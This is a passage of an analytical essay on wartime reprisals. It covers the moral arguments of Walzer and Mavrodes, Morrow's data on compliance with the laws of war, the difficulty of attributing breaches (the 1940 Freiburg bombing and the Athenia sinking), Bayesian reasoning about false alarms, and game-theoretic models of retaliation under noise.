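But those who defend reprisals purely as deterrence have trouble explaining why the law limits them by the size of the original breach. The lawyers Myres McDougal and Florentino Feliciano proposed allowing whatever violence is reasonably designed to make the enemy stop. At Annecy, killing 10 or 20 Germans might have been enough to do that. Against a stubborn enemy, the same test could permit a state to kill far more people than the enemy had killed. In occupied Europe, German forces often shot ten hostages for every German killed, and Walzer notes that this practice was universally condemned.

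### The people who suffer the reprisal

Even if the shootings at Annecy did save French lives, the 80 Germans died for something that other people had done. Nahlik calls this the essential injustice of reprisals.

Walzer describes reprisal as "deterrence without retribution". Criminal law tries to deter crime by punishing the guilty. In war, a government often cannot reach the guilty, so it deters them by harming people it can reach. Walzer argues that this treats prisoners merely as a means to deter others. A prisoner suspected of murdering partisans should have a trial, and it would be absurd to treat a prisoner who is not suspected of any crime worse than that.

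Walzer also doubts that killing prisoners is ever a last resort. The FFI could have published the names of Germans who shot partisans and promised to try them, or, at greater risk to itself, raided the prisons where the Germans held its comrades. If the raids failed, it could only try again. In a footnote, he asks why an army in this position does not hide its prisoners and announce that it has shot them, though he could find no case in which anyone tried this.

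Walzer therefore condemns all reprisals against innocent people, whether they are prisoners or civilians in an enemy city. He accepts that the side that breaks the rules first is guiltier than the side that responds, but he holds that both sides' duties to their prisoners are unconditional. He thinks differently about rules that only restrict which weapons soldiers may use against each other. Soldiers have no basic moral right to face one weapon rather than another, so he thinks Churchill was justified in warning Germany that the Allies would answer gas with gas.

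In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), the American philosopher George Mavrodes disputed the argument, made by Elizabeth Anscombe, John Ford and Paul Ramsey, that armies must not deliberately kill civilians because civilians are innocent. He objected that civilians are not necessarily more innocent than soldiers, since a conscript may hate the war he has to fight in and a civilian may eagerly support it.

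Mavrodes then imagined a statesman who wants to make war less destructive and thinks of replacing it with single combat between two champions. If both countries adopted this practice, each would have a duty to accept the result. If only one did, its champion would face the other country's army. Mavrodes argued that the rule against killing civilians belongs to a similar but less ambitious practice, in which countries let their armies settle the dispute. The duty not to kill civilians resembles a driver's duty to keep to the right, which is serious but exists only where other drivers do the same.

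If Mavrodes is correct, the immunity of civilians is a conditional limit. An enemy that bombs cities as a matter of policy may end the practice of sparing civilians, and with it the special duty not to bomb the enemy's cities. Other duties would remain, such as the duty not to kill people pointlessly. This argument supports release from the rule more directly than it supports reprisals, which presuppose that the rule still binds. Anyone who accepts it would also have to decide how many breaches end the practice, since a single breach does not.

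Walzer's position is more convincing for people who take no part in the fighting. A child in a bombed city has neither made nor broken any agreement. Mavrodes can say that her death would be terrible, but once the practice has ended, his account gives her no more protection than it gives a conscript. His account fits restrictions on weapons better, and there the two largely agree that an enemy's breach can change what a side may do. Few others have developed the debate. Lazar (2017) lists reprisals among the topics in Walzer's book that later writers "inexplicably" neglected.

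### Compliance in twentieth-century wars

Morrow and Jo (2006) collected data on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, they rated how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners of war, aerial bombing and chemical and biological weapons. French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. They relied mainly on historians, and on press reports where they had to. They scored the seriousness and frequency of breaches from one to four, and Morrow grouped the results into four levels of compliance.

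Morrow presented the main findings in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and gave detailed figures in a 2009 book draft. Of 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance and 21% low compliance. In the remaining 6%, a side committed serious breaches so often that the rule hardly mattered.

Morrow found that enemies tended to behave alike. Of the 1,066 cases he compared, both sides were at the same level of conduct in 580 and more than one level apart in only 76. Because each side's conduct affects the other's, such a comparison can overstate the link, so he also used a statistical method that corrects for this. The link remained, though his model left much of the variation unexplained.

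Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea and aerial bombing. It was worse on cultural property, the wounded and prisoners, and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow explains this order by who can commit a breach. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders supply it, and the decision to commit a breach in the air or at sea often lies with a pilot or ship captain. But anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian, even if the government has forbidden it.

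The two sides' conduct also matched more closely on the four subjects with better compliance. Their scores differed by an average of 0.45 points on these subjects, against 0.61 on the other four, largely because the better-kept subjects include many wars in which neither side committed a breach. Among cases with at least one breach, the gap was wider on the better-kept subjects, at 0.84 points against 0.64 on the others. So when one side broke one of the better-kept rules, the other often did not match the breach.

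In Morrow's main analysis, each side responded between 28% and 162% more strongly to the other's breaches when both had ratified the relevant treaty than in other cases. In a simpler comparison, the two sides' conduct matched about as closely when both had ratified as when neither had. The match was weakest, and overall compliance worst, when only one side had ratified. On the four subjects with better compliance, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had. Once a breach occurred on these subjects, however, ratification by both sides did not improve compliance.

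When one side committed a breach, the other usually did so soon after, though the second breach may not have been retaliation. Morrow estimated that a side had about a five in six chance of committing its own first breach within five days of the enemy's, and a 95% chance within a month. If the enemy had not committed a breach first, the chance of a breach in the first month of a war was about 15%. He found little sign that states regularly answered a breach on one subject with a breach on another.

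Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco were more pessimistic about treaties in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006). They studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and counted the civilians each side killed intentionally. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer civilians than other states. This was also true of democracies that had joined, and of wars in which both sides had joined. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars fought for expansive aims.

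The two studies partly agree, since Morrow also found that compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians. They differ on whether ratification restrains democracies, perhaps because Morrow combined many kinds of breach while Valentino and his colleagues counted deaths. Valentino's team argues that states target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage war production. If they are right, a threat of reprisal would have to outweigh a gain that the enemy thinks might win the war.

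Morrow finds that enemies behave alike in war and concludes that reciprocity enforces the laws of war, but his figures do not establish that reprisals deter. Each case has one rating for the whole war, so a breach that a reprisal quickly stopped may look the same as an exchange that neither side could stop. Revenge would also make enemies behave alike, as would a bitter war that made both armies more brutal. The speed of the replies is not proof of reciprocity either, because a government may have planned its breach before the enemy committed one. Morrow acknowledges that where both sides kept the rules, they may have done so for their own reasons.

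A close match between the two sides' conduct can also be a sign that deterrence has failed. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain replied with gas that September. Both sides kept using gas until the end of the war, by which time it was commonplace on the Western Front.

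## Deciding whether the enemy has broken a limit

The chlorine attack at Ypres left little doubt about who had released the gas or whether they had meant to. Many apparent breaches are harder to judge, because the question "did they break the limit?" contains six others:

- What happened?
- Who did it?
- Who ordered it?
- Did they mean to do it?
- Was it unlawful, or outside the agreed limit?
- Will they do it again?

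To lawyers and intelligence officers, attribution means establishing who committed an act and on whose authority. A government may be certain of one fact about an attack and know nothing about the others. A crater proves that something exploded, and a fragment may show which country made the bomb, but neither shows what the crew thought they were attacking.

Some of the questions matter only for certain limits. Intent is essential under Britain's reservation to Protocol I but not under the old reservations on gas. A government considering a reprisal also has to answer the last question.

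### Events that look alike

Suppose two sides in a war have each promised not to bomb the other's cities, and bombs then fall on a residential district on one side. The other side may have broken its promise deliberately, but there are several other possible explanations, and the bombing would look much the same to the people under it.

| What really happened | Why it resembles a deliberate breach | What could reveal the difference |
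|---|---|---|
| Accident: the crew got lost or their equipment failed | The aircraft, bombs and damage are the same | Weather, flight times, other targets on the route |
| Unauthorised act: a pilot or local commander ignored orders | The attackers belong to the enemy's forces and aimed at the district | The orders, and how the enemy treats the offender |
| Third party's act: another state, or the victim's own air force, dropped the bombs | Few people on the ground can identify an aircraft | Markings, bomb parts, records of friendly flights |
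| Misread lawful attack: the enemy aimed at a military target nearby | The victim sees dead civilians and may not know of the target | The pattern of impacts and the use of nearby buildings |
| No attack: the first report was wrong | Officials act before anyone inspects the site | A visit to the site |

Even the last case has occurred. On 2 August 1914, the day before Germany declared war on France, German newspapers reported that French aircraft had bombed railway lines near Nuremberg. There had been no bombing. The railway office that had alerted the General Staff failed to pass on the correction.

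Repetition does not prove intent either. On 1 April 1944, American bombers heading for the German city of Ludwigshafen lost their way and dropped 400 bombs on Schaffhausen, in neutral Switzerland. Swissinfo (2019) recounts that a few months later an envoy of President Roosevelt saw American aircraft bomb other Swiss towns, also by mistake. Accidents keep happening while their causes remain, and aircrews in both world wars often had no reliable way to find their position.

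### Freiburg, 10 May 1940

Germany began its offensive in the west on 10 May 1940. That afternoon bombs fell on Freiburg, a German city near the French border. They killed 57 people (22 children, 13 women, 11 civilian men and 11 soldiers) and injured another 101.

German radio blamed enemy aircraft the same night. The official news agency described Freiburg as an open city without military installations, although the city had an airfield and a barracks. The agency threatened that Germany would answer any further planned attack on its population by sending five times as many aircraft against a British or French city.

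The aircraft were in fact German. In October 1954, the state government of Baden-Württemberg asked the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich to investigate, and Anton Hoch (1956) published the results in *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*. He considered five explanations: a German attack on Hitler's orders, a German mistake or emergency release of bombs, a planned enemy attack, an enemy attack disguised with German aircraft or bombs, and an enemy mistake.

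Eyewitnesses could not settle the matter. Some remembered a single aircraft and others two, three, six or eighteen. They also disagreed about how high the aircraft flew and from which direction. Clouds had covered much of the sky, and Hoch adds that people naturally assume falling bombs come from an enemy.

Trained observers on the Lorettoberg, a hill outside the city, had seen German markings through binoculars and correctly identified the aircraft as Heinkel He 111 bombers. An intelligence officer at the regional air force headquarters in Munich included their observations in a report at about five o'clock that afternoon. The officer also mentioned a French Potez 63 that had crossed the Rhine in the area, but ruled it out because of the timing.

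The bombs provided stronger evidence. The city counted 69, of which 25 had failed to explode. On 16 May an air force ordnance office identified one of these as a German 50-kilogram bomb. Its whistle, which made the bomb scream as it fell, was fastened with screws as well as rivets. Inquiries at the munitions depots traced this unusual repair to three airfields: Landsberg, Memmingen and Lechfeld. An intelligence note of 17 May recorded that no bombers had left Memmingen or Lechfeld at the relevant time. Nine had left Landsberg for France, and three had come back early.

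The leader of those three, whom Hoch calls Lieutenant S., had lost the rest of his squadron in cloud over the Black Forest. He believed he had bombed a French airfield near Dijon. His group commander later recalled comparing the flight times with him. The time between the attack and the landing was far too short for a return from Dijon, but it fitted one from Freiburg. S. was distraught when he realised what he had done.

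The bombing of Freiburg shows why "was it deliberate?" is too vague a question. The crews dropped their bombs on purpose, but over the wrong country. They had orders to attack an airfield, and the map of the impacts shows that they aimed at one.

### How the truth disappeared

Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was furious at first. He complained that the air force had disgraced itself and ordered inquiries into the bomber units. By evening he was in a good mood and rubbed his hands when the radio blamed the enemy. The group commander told his superior what he had learned from S. but kept it from his squadron leaders. Higher up, the air force dropped the legal proceedings against the crews and ordered the judge in charge to keep silent.

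A second technical inquiry received fragments of 12 to 16 bombs, but none of the unexploded bombs or fuses that could have shown where the bombs came from. The officer in charge thought the bombs looked German but were old, and might have passed into foreign hands after the Spanish Civil War. Hoch found it hard to believe that experts had left out the most useful pieces by chance. He could not establish exactly when Hitler learned the truth, but thought it unlikely that anyone had kept it from him.

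German propagandists first blamed the French. A government pamphlet quoted an American newspaper report and inserted the words "by French aircraft", which the original did not contain. The propagandists later blamed the Royal Air Force. In speeches in July and December 1940, Hitler cited Freiburg as the start of Britain's unrestricted air war, and Goebbels, his propaganda minister, was still using it in 1943. The false accusation gave Germany a public excuse for bombing cities, but there is little reason to think it set off the bombing, because Germany did not carry out its threat of fivefold retaliation until much later.

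An enemy's denial can also be honest but wrong. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine mistakenly sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing about 120 people. According to Hoch, the German navy denied responsibility in good faith because its records contained no such attack. The navy learned the truth by 27 September, when the submarine returned. Hitler ordered the navy to keep it secret, and German propaganda then accused Churchill of blowing up the ship. Treating the first denial as a lie would have been a mistake, even though Britain would have been right to reject it.

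### How much an alarm proves

Because these events look alike, the value of a warning depends on how common deliberate breaches are. Suppose that 2% of suspicious incidents are deliberate breaches, and that a detector, such as a sensor, a team of analysts or a computer program, raises an alarm for 95% of those breaches and 5% of the other incidents. These figures are invented for illustration.

Out of 20,000 incidents, 400 are deliberate breaches. The detector flags 380 of these, but also flags 980 of the other 19,600. Only 380 of its 1,360 alarms are correct, so an alarm means about a 28% chance of a deliberate breach. The detector is fairly accurate, but deliberate breaches are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

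Suppose a second, equally accurate detector examines the same 1,360 incidents. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it confirms 361 of the 380 real breaches and 49 of the 980 false alarms. After two alarms, the chance of a deliberate breach is 361 out of 410, or about 88%. A third independent alarm would raise it to about 99%.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If 20% of incidents were deliberate breaches, one alarm would imply an 83% chance that the enemy had broken the limit deliberately, compared with less than 4% if only 0.2% were. Two officials can therefore agree on everything the detector has found and still disagree about whether the enemy meant to break the limit, because one expected deliberate breaches and the other did not.

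### Sources that share their errors

A second alarm raises the chance to 88% only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both use the same radar track or the same informant, whatever misled one will often mislead the other. Suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, instead of 5% of them. It then also flags 361 real breaches and 490 innocent incidents, so the chance of a real breach after two alarms is only about 42%. If it just copies the first, the chance stays at 28%, however many copies there are.

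In a later account of the Freiburg bombing, the British military historian J. F. C. Fuller gave the wrong date, 11 May. He followed this with a quotation from J. M. Spaight, a British Air Ministry official, about Britain starting to bomb targets in Germany. German writers then cited Spaight as a British witness to British guilt, although his book does not mention Freiburg. A reader might have counted an official, a historian and several journalists as separate sources when they all depended on Fuller's mistake.

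Hoch's evidence is better because it came from separate sources. An observer on the Lorettoberg could have misidentified an aircraft, but that error would not explain the screws in a bomb's whistle or the early landing of three bombers at Landsberg. Hoch also gave weight to witnesses in Wiesbaden and Nuremberg, who had heard at the time that the aircraft were German and had no failure of their own to excuse. Their evidence adds less than it seems to, since what they heard may have come from the same observers on the hill.

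Sources can also share an assumption. Two analysts with separate photographs may both call an accident deliberate if both believe that enemy crews never get lost. More evidence about one question may not help answer another. Ten photographs of a crater establish that a bomb fell, but they would look the same whether or not the crew meant to hit that street.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis describes this kind of error in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). In April 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But the ships were on their way to invade Norway, and an invasion fleet would have begun on the same course. Jervis argues that officials should have had less confidence in their interpretation because the evidence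 fitted both explanations, though he does not call the interpretation foolish.

### How sure a government should be

A government deciding whether to end a limit has to consider both the probability, p, that the enemy has deliberately broken it and the harm that each of two mistakes would do. Let F be the harm from ending the limit when the enemy has not deliberately broken it, and let M be the harm from keeping the limit when the enemy has.

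If the government ends the limit, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it keeps the limit, its expected cost is p × M. Ending the limit is the better choice only if

(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

F includes the harm that both sides do once the limit is gone, and the difficulty of restoring it. M includes the harm that the enemy does while its opponent holds back, and any further breaches that this restraint encourages. If F is nine times M, the threshold is 90%. Two independent alarms raise the probability of a breach only to 88%. With M set at 1, ending the limit at 88% has an expected loss of about 1.08, compared with 0.88 for keeping it. A third independent alarm would be enough to justify ending the limit.

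Other ratios lead to very different policies. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and two alarms are enough to end the limit. If wrongly keeping the limit is three times as bad as wrongly ending it, the threshold falls to 25%, and a single alarm is enough even though it is probably false. A government might reasonably weigh the mistakes this way if the next attack could destroy its ability to respond.

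Jervis uses similar reasoning to defend some suspicion. He thinks governments tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but adds that correcting this tendency may not serve their interests. They may judge that an unnecessary arms race would do less harm than trusting an enemy. The formula supports restraint only where the limit is valuable and hard to replace, and where a missed breach would do limited damage.

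The formula is also a simplification. Nobody can measure F and M precisely, and officials who want to retaliate can choose figures that support them. The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that a government has only two choices, although it can often wait. At Freiburg the decisive report on the bomb took six days. If waiting a few days would do little harm and may bring new evidence, a government should usually wait even when the probability is already above the threshold. The duty to inquire carefully before a reprisal leads to the same conclusion.

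### Why governments see a plan

Even a careful calculation goes wrong if officials misunderstand how the enemy works. Jervis proposes that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is, and to underestimate how much of it comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore instructions.

Jervis's explanation is that officials see the confusion inside their own government but only the results of the enemy's decisions. They look for a rational purpose behind those results, although they know that the same method could not explain their own policies. People make this mistake outside war too. He cites research finding that each party in the US House of Representatives tends to see the other as more disciplined, and that employers and unions may each wrongly believe that the other side's headquarters controls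 its negotiators.

In the late 1880s this tendency complicated a dispute between Germany and the United States over Samoa. Both governments were trying to reach a settlement, but their agents in the islands behaved provocatively against their wishes. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each therefore thought the other was hostile and could not understand why the other thought the same of it.

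Jervis adds that a government harmed by another's action tends to believe the harm was intended. This matters especially in bombing, where the damage is a poor guide to the intended target. Citing George Quester's study of the air war, he notes that neither Britain nor Germany could bomb as accurately as it thought. A government that overestimates bombing accuracy can easily mistake a stray bomb for a deliberate attack. According to Sallagar's *The Road to Total War* (1969), the German crews who bombed London on 24 August 1940 did so by accident, but people on the ground could not tell.

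The Freiburg case produced the same error after the war. In December 1947 the state chancellery of Baden announced that German aircraft had bombed the city on a treacherous order from Hitler. It relied on a private opinion from Franz Halder, a former chief of the army general staff, which it had not checked. German aircraft had bombed the city, but because a lieutenant got lost in cloud, not because Hitler ordered it. A plot was easy to believe because Hitler had started a war of conquest and lied about Freiburg for years.

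Experience may not make people better at judging whether the enemy has broken a limit. Jervis describes an experiment in which advanced police students saw violence in ambiguous pictures more often than beginners did. Specialists trained to detect breaches might similarly catch more of them but also raise more false alarms, and Jervis considers it very hard to say whether such training reduces errors overall.

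His ideas are hypotheses supported by selected cases and laboratory experiments, which do not show how often governments make each mistake. Governments also make the opposite mistake of excusing deliberate attacks. An enemy that knows its opponent will excuse accidents can disguise deliberate attacks as accidents, or encourage its commanders to exceed their orders and then disown them. A high threshold makes this easier. Investigating who gave the order and watching whether the enemy disciplines those responsible offers better protection than assuming that the enemy's leaders ordered every act.

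Jervis also recommends assigning some officials to look for evidence against the government's interpretation. It helps to present that evidence all at once, because officials can explain away each piece if it arrives separately. At Freiburg, an official could have dismissed the observers as mistaken, the bomb as captured stock and the early landing as a coincidence, but dismissing all three together would have been much harder. Jervis accepts that such safeguards take resources from other work, increase disagreement inside a government and cannot eliminate misperception.

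## Retaliation when observations are unreliable

No safeguard will catch every false alarm, so it matters what a policy of retaliation does after a mistake. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a model of war, cooperating means keeping to a limit and defecting means breaching it.

### Restraint as a repeated game

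In each round both sides choose at the same time and then score points. The standard payoffs, which Grim (1996) takes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Enemy keeps the limit | Enemy breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Side keeps the limit | 3 points each | 0 points, enemy 5 |
| Side breaches it | 5 points, enemy 0 | 1 point each |

In a single round, a side always scores more by committing a breach. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the enemy holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the enemy breaches too. But if both sides reason this way, each scores 1 when it could have scored 3.

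Repetition can make restraint worthwhile, because a breach now may bring retaliation later. Axelrod (2000) calls this effect "the shadow of the future". The effect depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If both knew which round was last, neither would fear retaliation for a breach in that round, so both would breach. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

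Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last observed move. Suppose an enemy breaches once against a tit-for-tat player and then returns to restraint. The enemy scores 5 instead of 3 in the round of the breach, then 0 instead of 3 in the next round, when the tit-for-tat player retaliates. If w is the chance that another round follows, the enemy gains 2 points and loses an expected 3 × w, so the breach raises its expected total score only if w is below two-thirds. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs, as Grim recounts, but those programs always received correct information about each other's moves.

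The game leaves out much of war. A side can only keep the limit or breach it, so it cannot protest, wait for an inquiry or answer a large breach with a small one. The payoffs are the same in every round, whereas a real breach may destroy the victim's ability to reply. The points measure what a breach is worth to a government, so the people being bombed count only as much as their government cares about them. A side that expects to win an exchange of air raids may prefer mutual bombing to mutual restraint, and then it is not in a prisoner's dilemma. The game is still useful for comparing rules of retaliation when some apparent breaches are accidents or never happened.

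### Two tit-for-tat players after an error

Noise means errors in carrying out an action or in observing the other side's action. The next table shows moves from an example in *Include noise*, part of the documentation for Axelrod, a software library for running such tournaments. Both players use tit-for-tat.

| Round | Side A | Side B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Restraint | Restraint | Each copies the other's restraint |
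| 4 | Breach | Restraint | A breaches by accident |
| 5 | Restraint | Breach | B answers A's accident |
| 6 | Breach | Restraint | A answers B's retaliation |
| 7 | Restraint | Breach | B answers again |
| 8 | Breach | Breach | A answers again, and B breaches by accident |
| 9–10 | Breach | Breach | Each answers the other's last breach |

Each side scores 22 points over the ten rounds instead of 30, although neither ever chose to breach first. While they take turns to retaliate, they average 2.5 points a round, because each scores 5 in one round and 0 in the next. After the second accident, each scores 1 a round. If the second error had instead made A's planned breach in round 8 fail, both sides would have held back and restraint would have resumed. Without another error, the retaliation continues indefinitely.

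The long-run average depends on how often errors move the players between these patterns. Let e be the chance that a side's move is the opposite of what it intended, and suppose e is small enough to ignore two errors in the same round. An error by either side during mutual restraint starts the alternating retaliation, with a probability of about 2e per round. An error during the alternation restores mutual restraint if it is made by the side that meant to breach, and leads to mutual breach if it is made by the side that meant to hold back, each with a probability of about e per round. An error by either side during mutual breach leads back to the alternation, again with a probability of about 2e per round.

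In the long run, the players must enter each pattern as often as they leave it. If R, A and B are the shares of rounds spent in mutual restraint, alternation and mutual breach, then

2e × R = e × A and 2e × B = e × A.

So A is twice R and twice B. The players spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual restraint, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual breach, and their average score is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

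The error rate cancels out of the long-run average, so making errors rarer only delays the decline. An exact calculation that allows for two errors at once gives the same result, as does one in which the sides act correctly but misread each other's moves. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, similarly found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. If each side errs 1% of the time, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and by round 100 the chance that both sides are holding back is only about 32%.

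These figures assume that errors in both directions are equally common, which favours tit-for-tat. In war, a crew that gets lost can easily bomb a city by accident, but an enemy is less likely to mistake a real raid for restraint. If 1% of intended restraint turned into a breach and only 0.1% of intended breaches turned into restraint, the long-run average would fall to about 1.26.

### A strategy that never forgives

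Under a harsher strategy, a side keeps to a conditional limit until it sees a breach and then abandons it permanently, so nobody can restore the limit. Some governments could have read their reservations to the gas ban as allowing this.

The threat of permanent retaliation is a stronger deterrent than tit-for-tat. A deliberate breach gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round, so it yields no net gain if w is at least one-half, compared with two-thirds for tit-for-tat. But a single false alarm then ends restraint permanently. If each side has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, the chance that neither has one is 98.01% (0.99 × 0.99), and the chance that restraint survives 100 rounds is about 13% (0.9801^100). Restraint would have ended in about half of such pairs by round 35.

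Better detectors only delay the breakdown of restraint. If false alarms were a tenth as common, restraint would survive 100 rounds about 82% of the time, but 1,000 rounds only about 14% of the time.

Tit-for-tat has less of an advantage here than one might expect. If false alarms are the only errors, so that nobody mistakes a breach for restraint, two tit-for-tat players also have only a 13% chance of being in mutual restraint after 100 rounds, because nothing in the strategy ends a quarrel once it has started. They would still score more in the next round, about 2.0 points on average compared with 1.3, because many pairs would be taking turns to retaliate instead of breaching together.

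### Generosity

Generous tit-for-tat always answers restraint with restraint and forgives each breach with probability g. A higher g ends accidental quarrels sooner, but if g is too high, the enemy can profit from deliberate breaches.

An enemy that breaches once and then returns to restraint gains 2 points at first. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, which would cost it 3 points. The breach does not pay if

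3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2,

so g can be at most one-third. An enemy that breaches in every round scores 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 when it does not, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no better than the 3 points from mutual restraint as long as g is at most one-half, so the limit of one-third is the one that matters. At exactly one-third, a single breach would leave the enemy no better or worse off, so a cautious player would forgive slightly less often.

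When g is one-third, a player retaliates for a breach two-thirds of the time, and an accidental breach leads to two more on average. If each side errs 1% of the time, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. Molander also found that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation.

*Evolution of Communication in Perfect and Imperfect Worlds* describes a simulation in which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a similar rate. They started with 121 strategies and let the more successful ones spread for 12,000 generations. The dominant strategy became steadily more generous until it forgave 30% of breaches, the available rate closest to one-third. But Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that such populations usually ended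 in constant defection and only occasionally became generous. The best rate also depends on who plays whom. In a model where players met only their neighbours, Grim found that forgiving two-thirds of breaches worked best.

### Contrition

Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of which side is in the wrong. A side loses good standing only by breaching against an enemy in good standing, and regains it by holding back. A side using this strategy retaliates only if it is in good standing and its enemy is not.

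Suppose both sides in the earlier table used this strategy. A breaches by accident in round 4 and knows it. In round 5, B retaliates while A holds back. An ordinary tit-for-tat player would retaliate in round 6, but A accepts that B's retaliation was justified, so both sides hold back and the retaliation ends. Two contrite players who each err 1% of the time average about 2.98 points. Their rule resembles the law of reprisal, under which a lawful reprisal does not justify a counter-reprisal.

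Contrition does not repair errors of observation. Suppose A holds back in round 4 but B thinks it saw a breach. B believes it is entitled to retaliate and does so in round 5. A knows it has done nothing wrong, so it treats B's move as unprovoked and retaliates in round 6. B thinks its own retaliation settled the matter, so it sees A's move as a new offence and retaliates in round 7. Because each believes the other started it, they keep taking turns retaliating, just as ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

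An accident has the same effect if the side responsible does not know about it. The German navy at first sincerely denied sinking the *Athenia*, so it would have seen any British retaliation then as unprovoked. Generosity can end a quarrel in either case, because a generous player does not need to know who made the mistake.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these remedies using tournaments, simulations in which successful strategies became more common, and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective against players that had. The noise in their study consisted of random errors in carrying out a choice, which contrition can correct. Their results therefore do not support relying on contrition where the main danger is a false report.

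Wu and Axelrod also examined Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move if it scored 3 or 5 points and switches if it scored 0 or 1. After an accidental breach, two Pavlov players both breach in the next round, score 1 each, and return to restraint. But Pavlov does badly against an enemy that always breaches. It switches back to restraint every second round, so it averages half a point while the enemy averages 3. They concluded that Pavlov was not robust.

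### How people play with noise

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) describes an experiment on how people handle random errors, in which 384 paid volunteers at Harvard played a repeated prisoner's dilemma over computers. After each round, a pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another; otherwise both players moved on to new partners. In the main treatments, the computer had a one in eight chance of reversing each move. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one the partner had intended.

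A player who cooperated gave up some points, and the partner gained 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as many, depending on the treatment. At a ratio of 1.5, no pair of strategies that relied on cooperation could be stable, and players cooperated 32% of the time. At the higher ratios they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time.

The researchers also varied the error rate at a ratio of 4:

| Chance that a move is reversed | Overall cooperation | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
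|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more patient when they knew that a defection might be an accident. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. At the lower error rate, this patience kept cooperation as high as it was without errors, but at the higher rate cooperation fell. Players were somewhat more patient at the lower rate than at the higher one, and Fudenberg and colleagues had no explanation for this.

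They then estimated which of 20 strategies each group was using. With an error rate of one in eight and a ratio of 4, about 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, while 7% used tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats also had the highest expected score of the strategies in use, 29.7 points per pairing, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for the strategy that never forgives and 21.0 for constant defection. Even so, about 23% of players always defected. They rarely tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection earned the most, so patience was worthwhile only when there was enough to gain from cooperation.

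Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (2002), also found that noise made people cooperate less with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and recommended generosity as the remedy.

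These results are good evidence that ordinary people become more patient when they expect accidents, but weaker evidence about governments at war. The players in Boston's suburbs risked a few dollars, knew the exact error rate and always saw accurately what their partner had done. A government does not know how often enemy crews get lost, and it may be wrong about whether an attack took place.

### When forgiveness invites disguised breaches

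An enemy who expects forgiveness may be tempted to disguise deliberate breaches as accidents. Some of the Harvard players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping that their partners would blame chance. But Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that at most 2% of players in any treatment cooperated once and then always defected, a share they could not distinguish from zero.

Predictable patience is easy to exploit. A player using tit-for-two-tats never retaliates against an enemy that breaches every other round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that enemy would average 4 points and the patient player 1.5. In the Harvard experiment, the gain from exploiting patience would have been smaller because players used many different strategies. At a ratio of 4, defecting first and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have scored only about 0.2% more than the best strategy in use. At a ratio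 of 2, the best way to exploit others would have scored more than 5% extra.

Generous tit-for-tat is harder to exploit, because the enemy cannot predict which breaches will go unanswered. It also ignores excuses. A disguised breach is as likely to draw retaliation as an open one, so the enemy gains nothing from the disguise. But this protection lasts only while g stays low enough, and one-third is not always low enough:

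- **The war may end soon.** Retaliation deters less if it may never come. If w is 90%, the highest safe g falls from 33% to about 26%, and at two-thirds it falls to zero.
- **A breach may be worth more.** If a one-sided breach scored 5.5 points instead of 5, a player could safely forgive only one in six. At 6 points, even certain retaliation would only cancel the gain.
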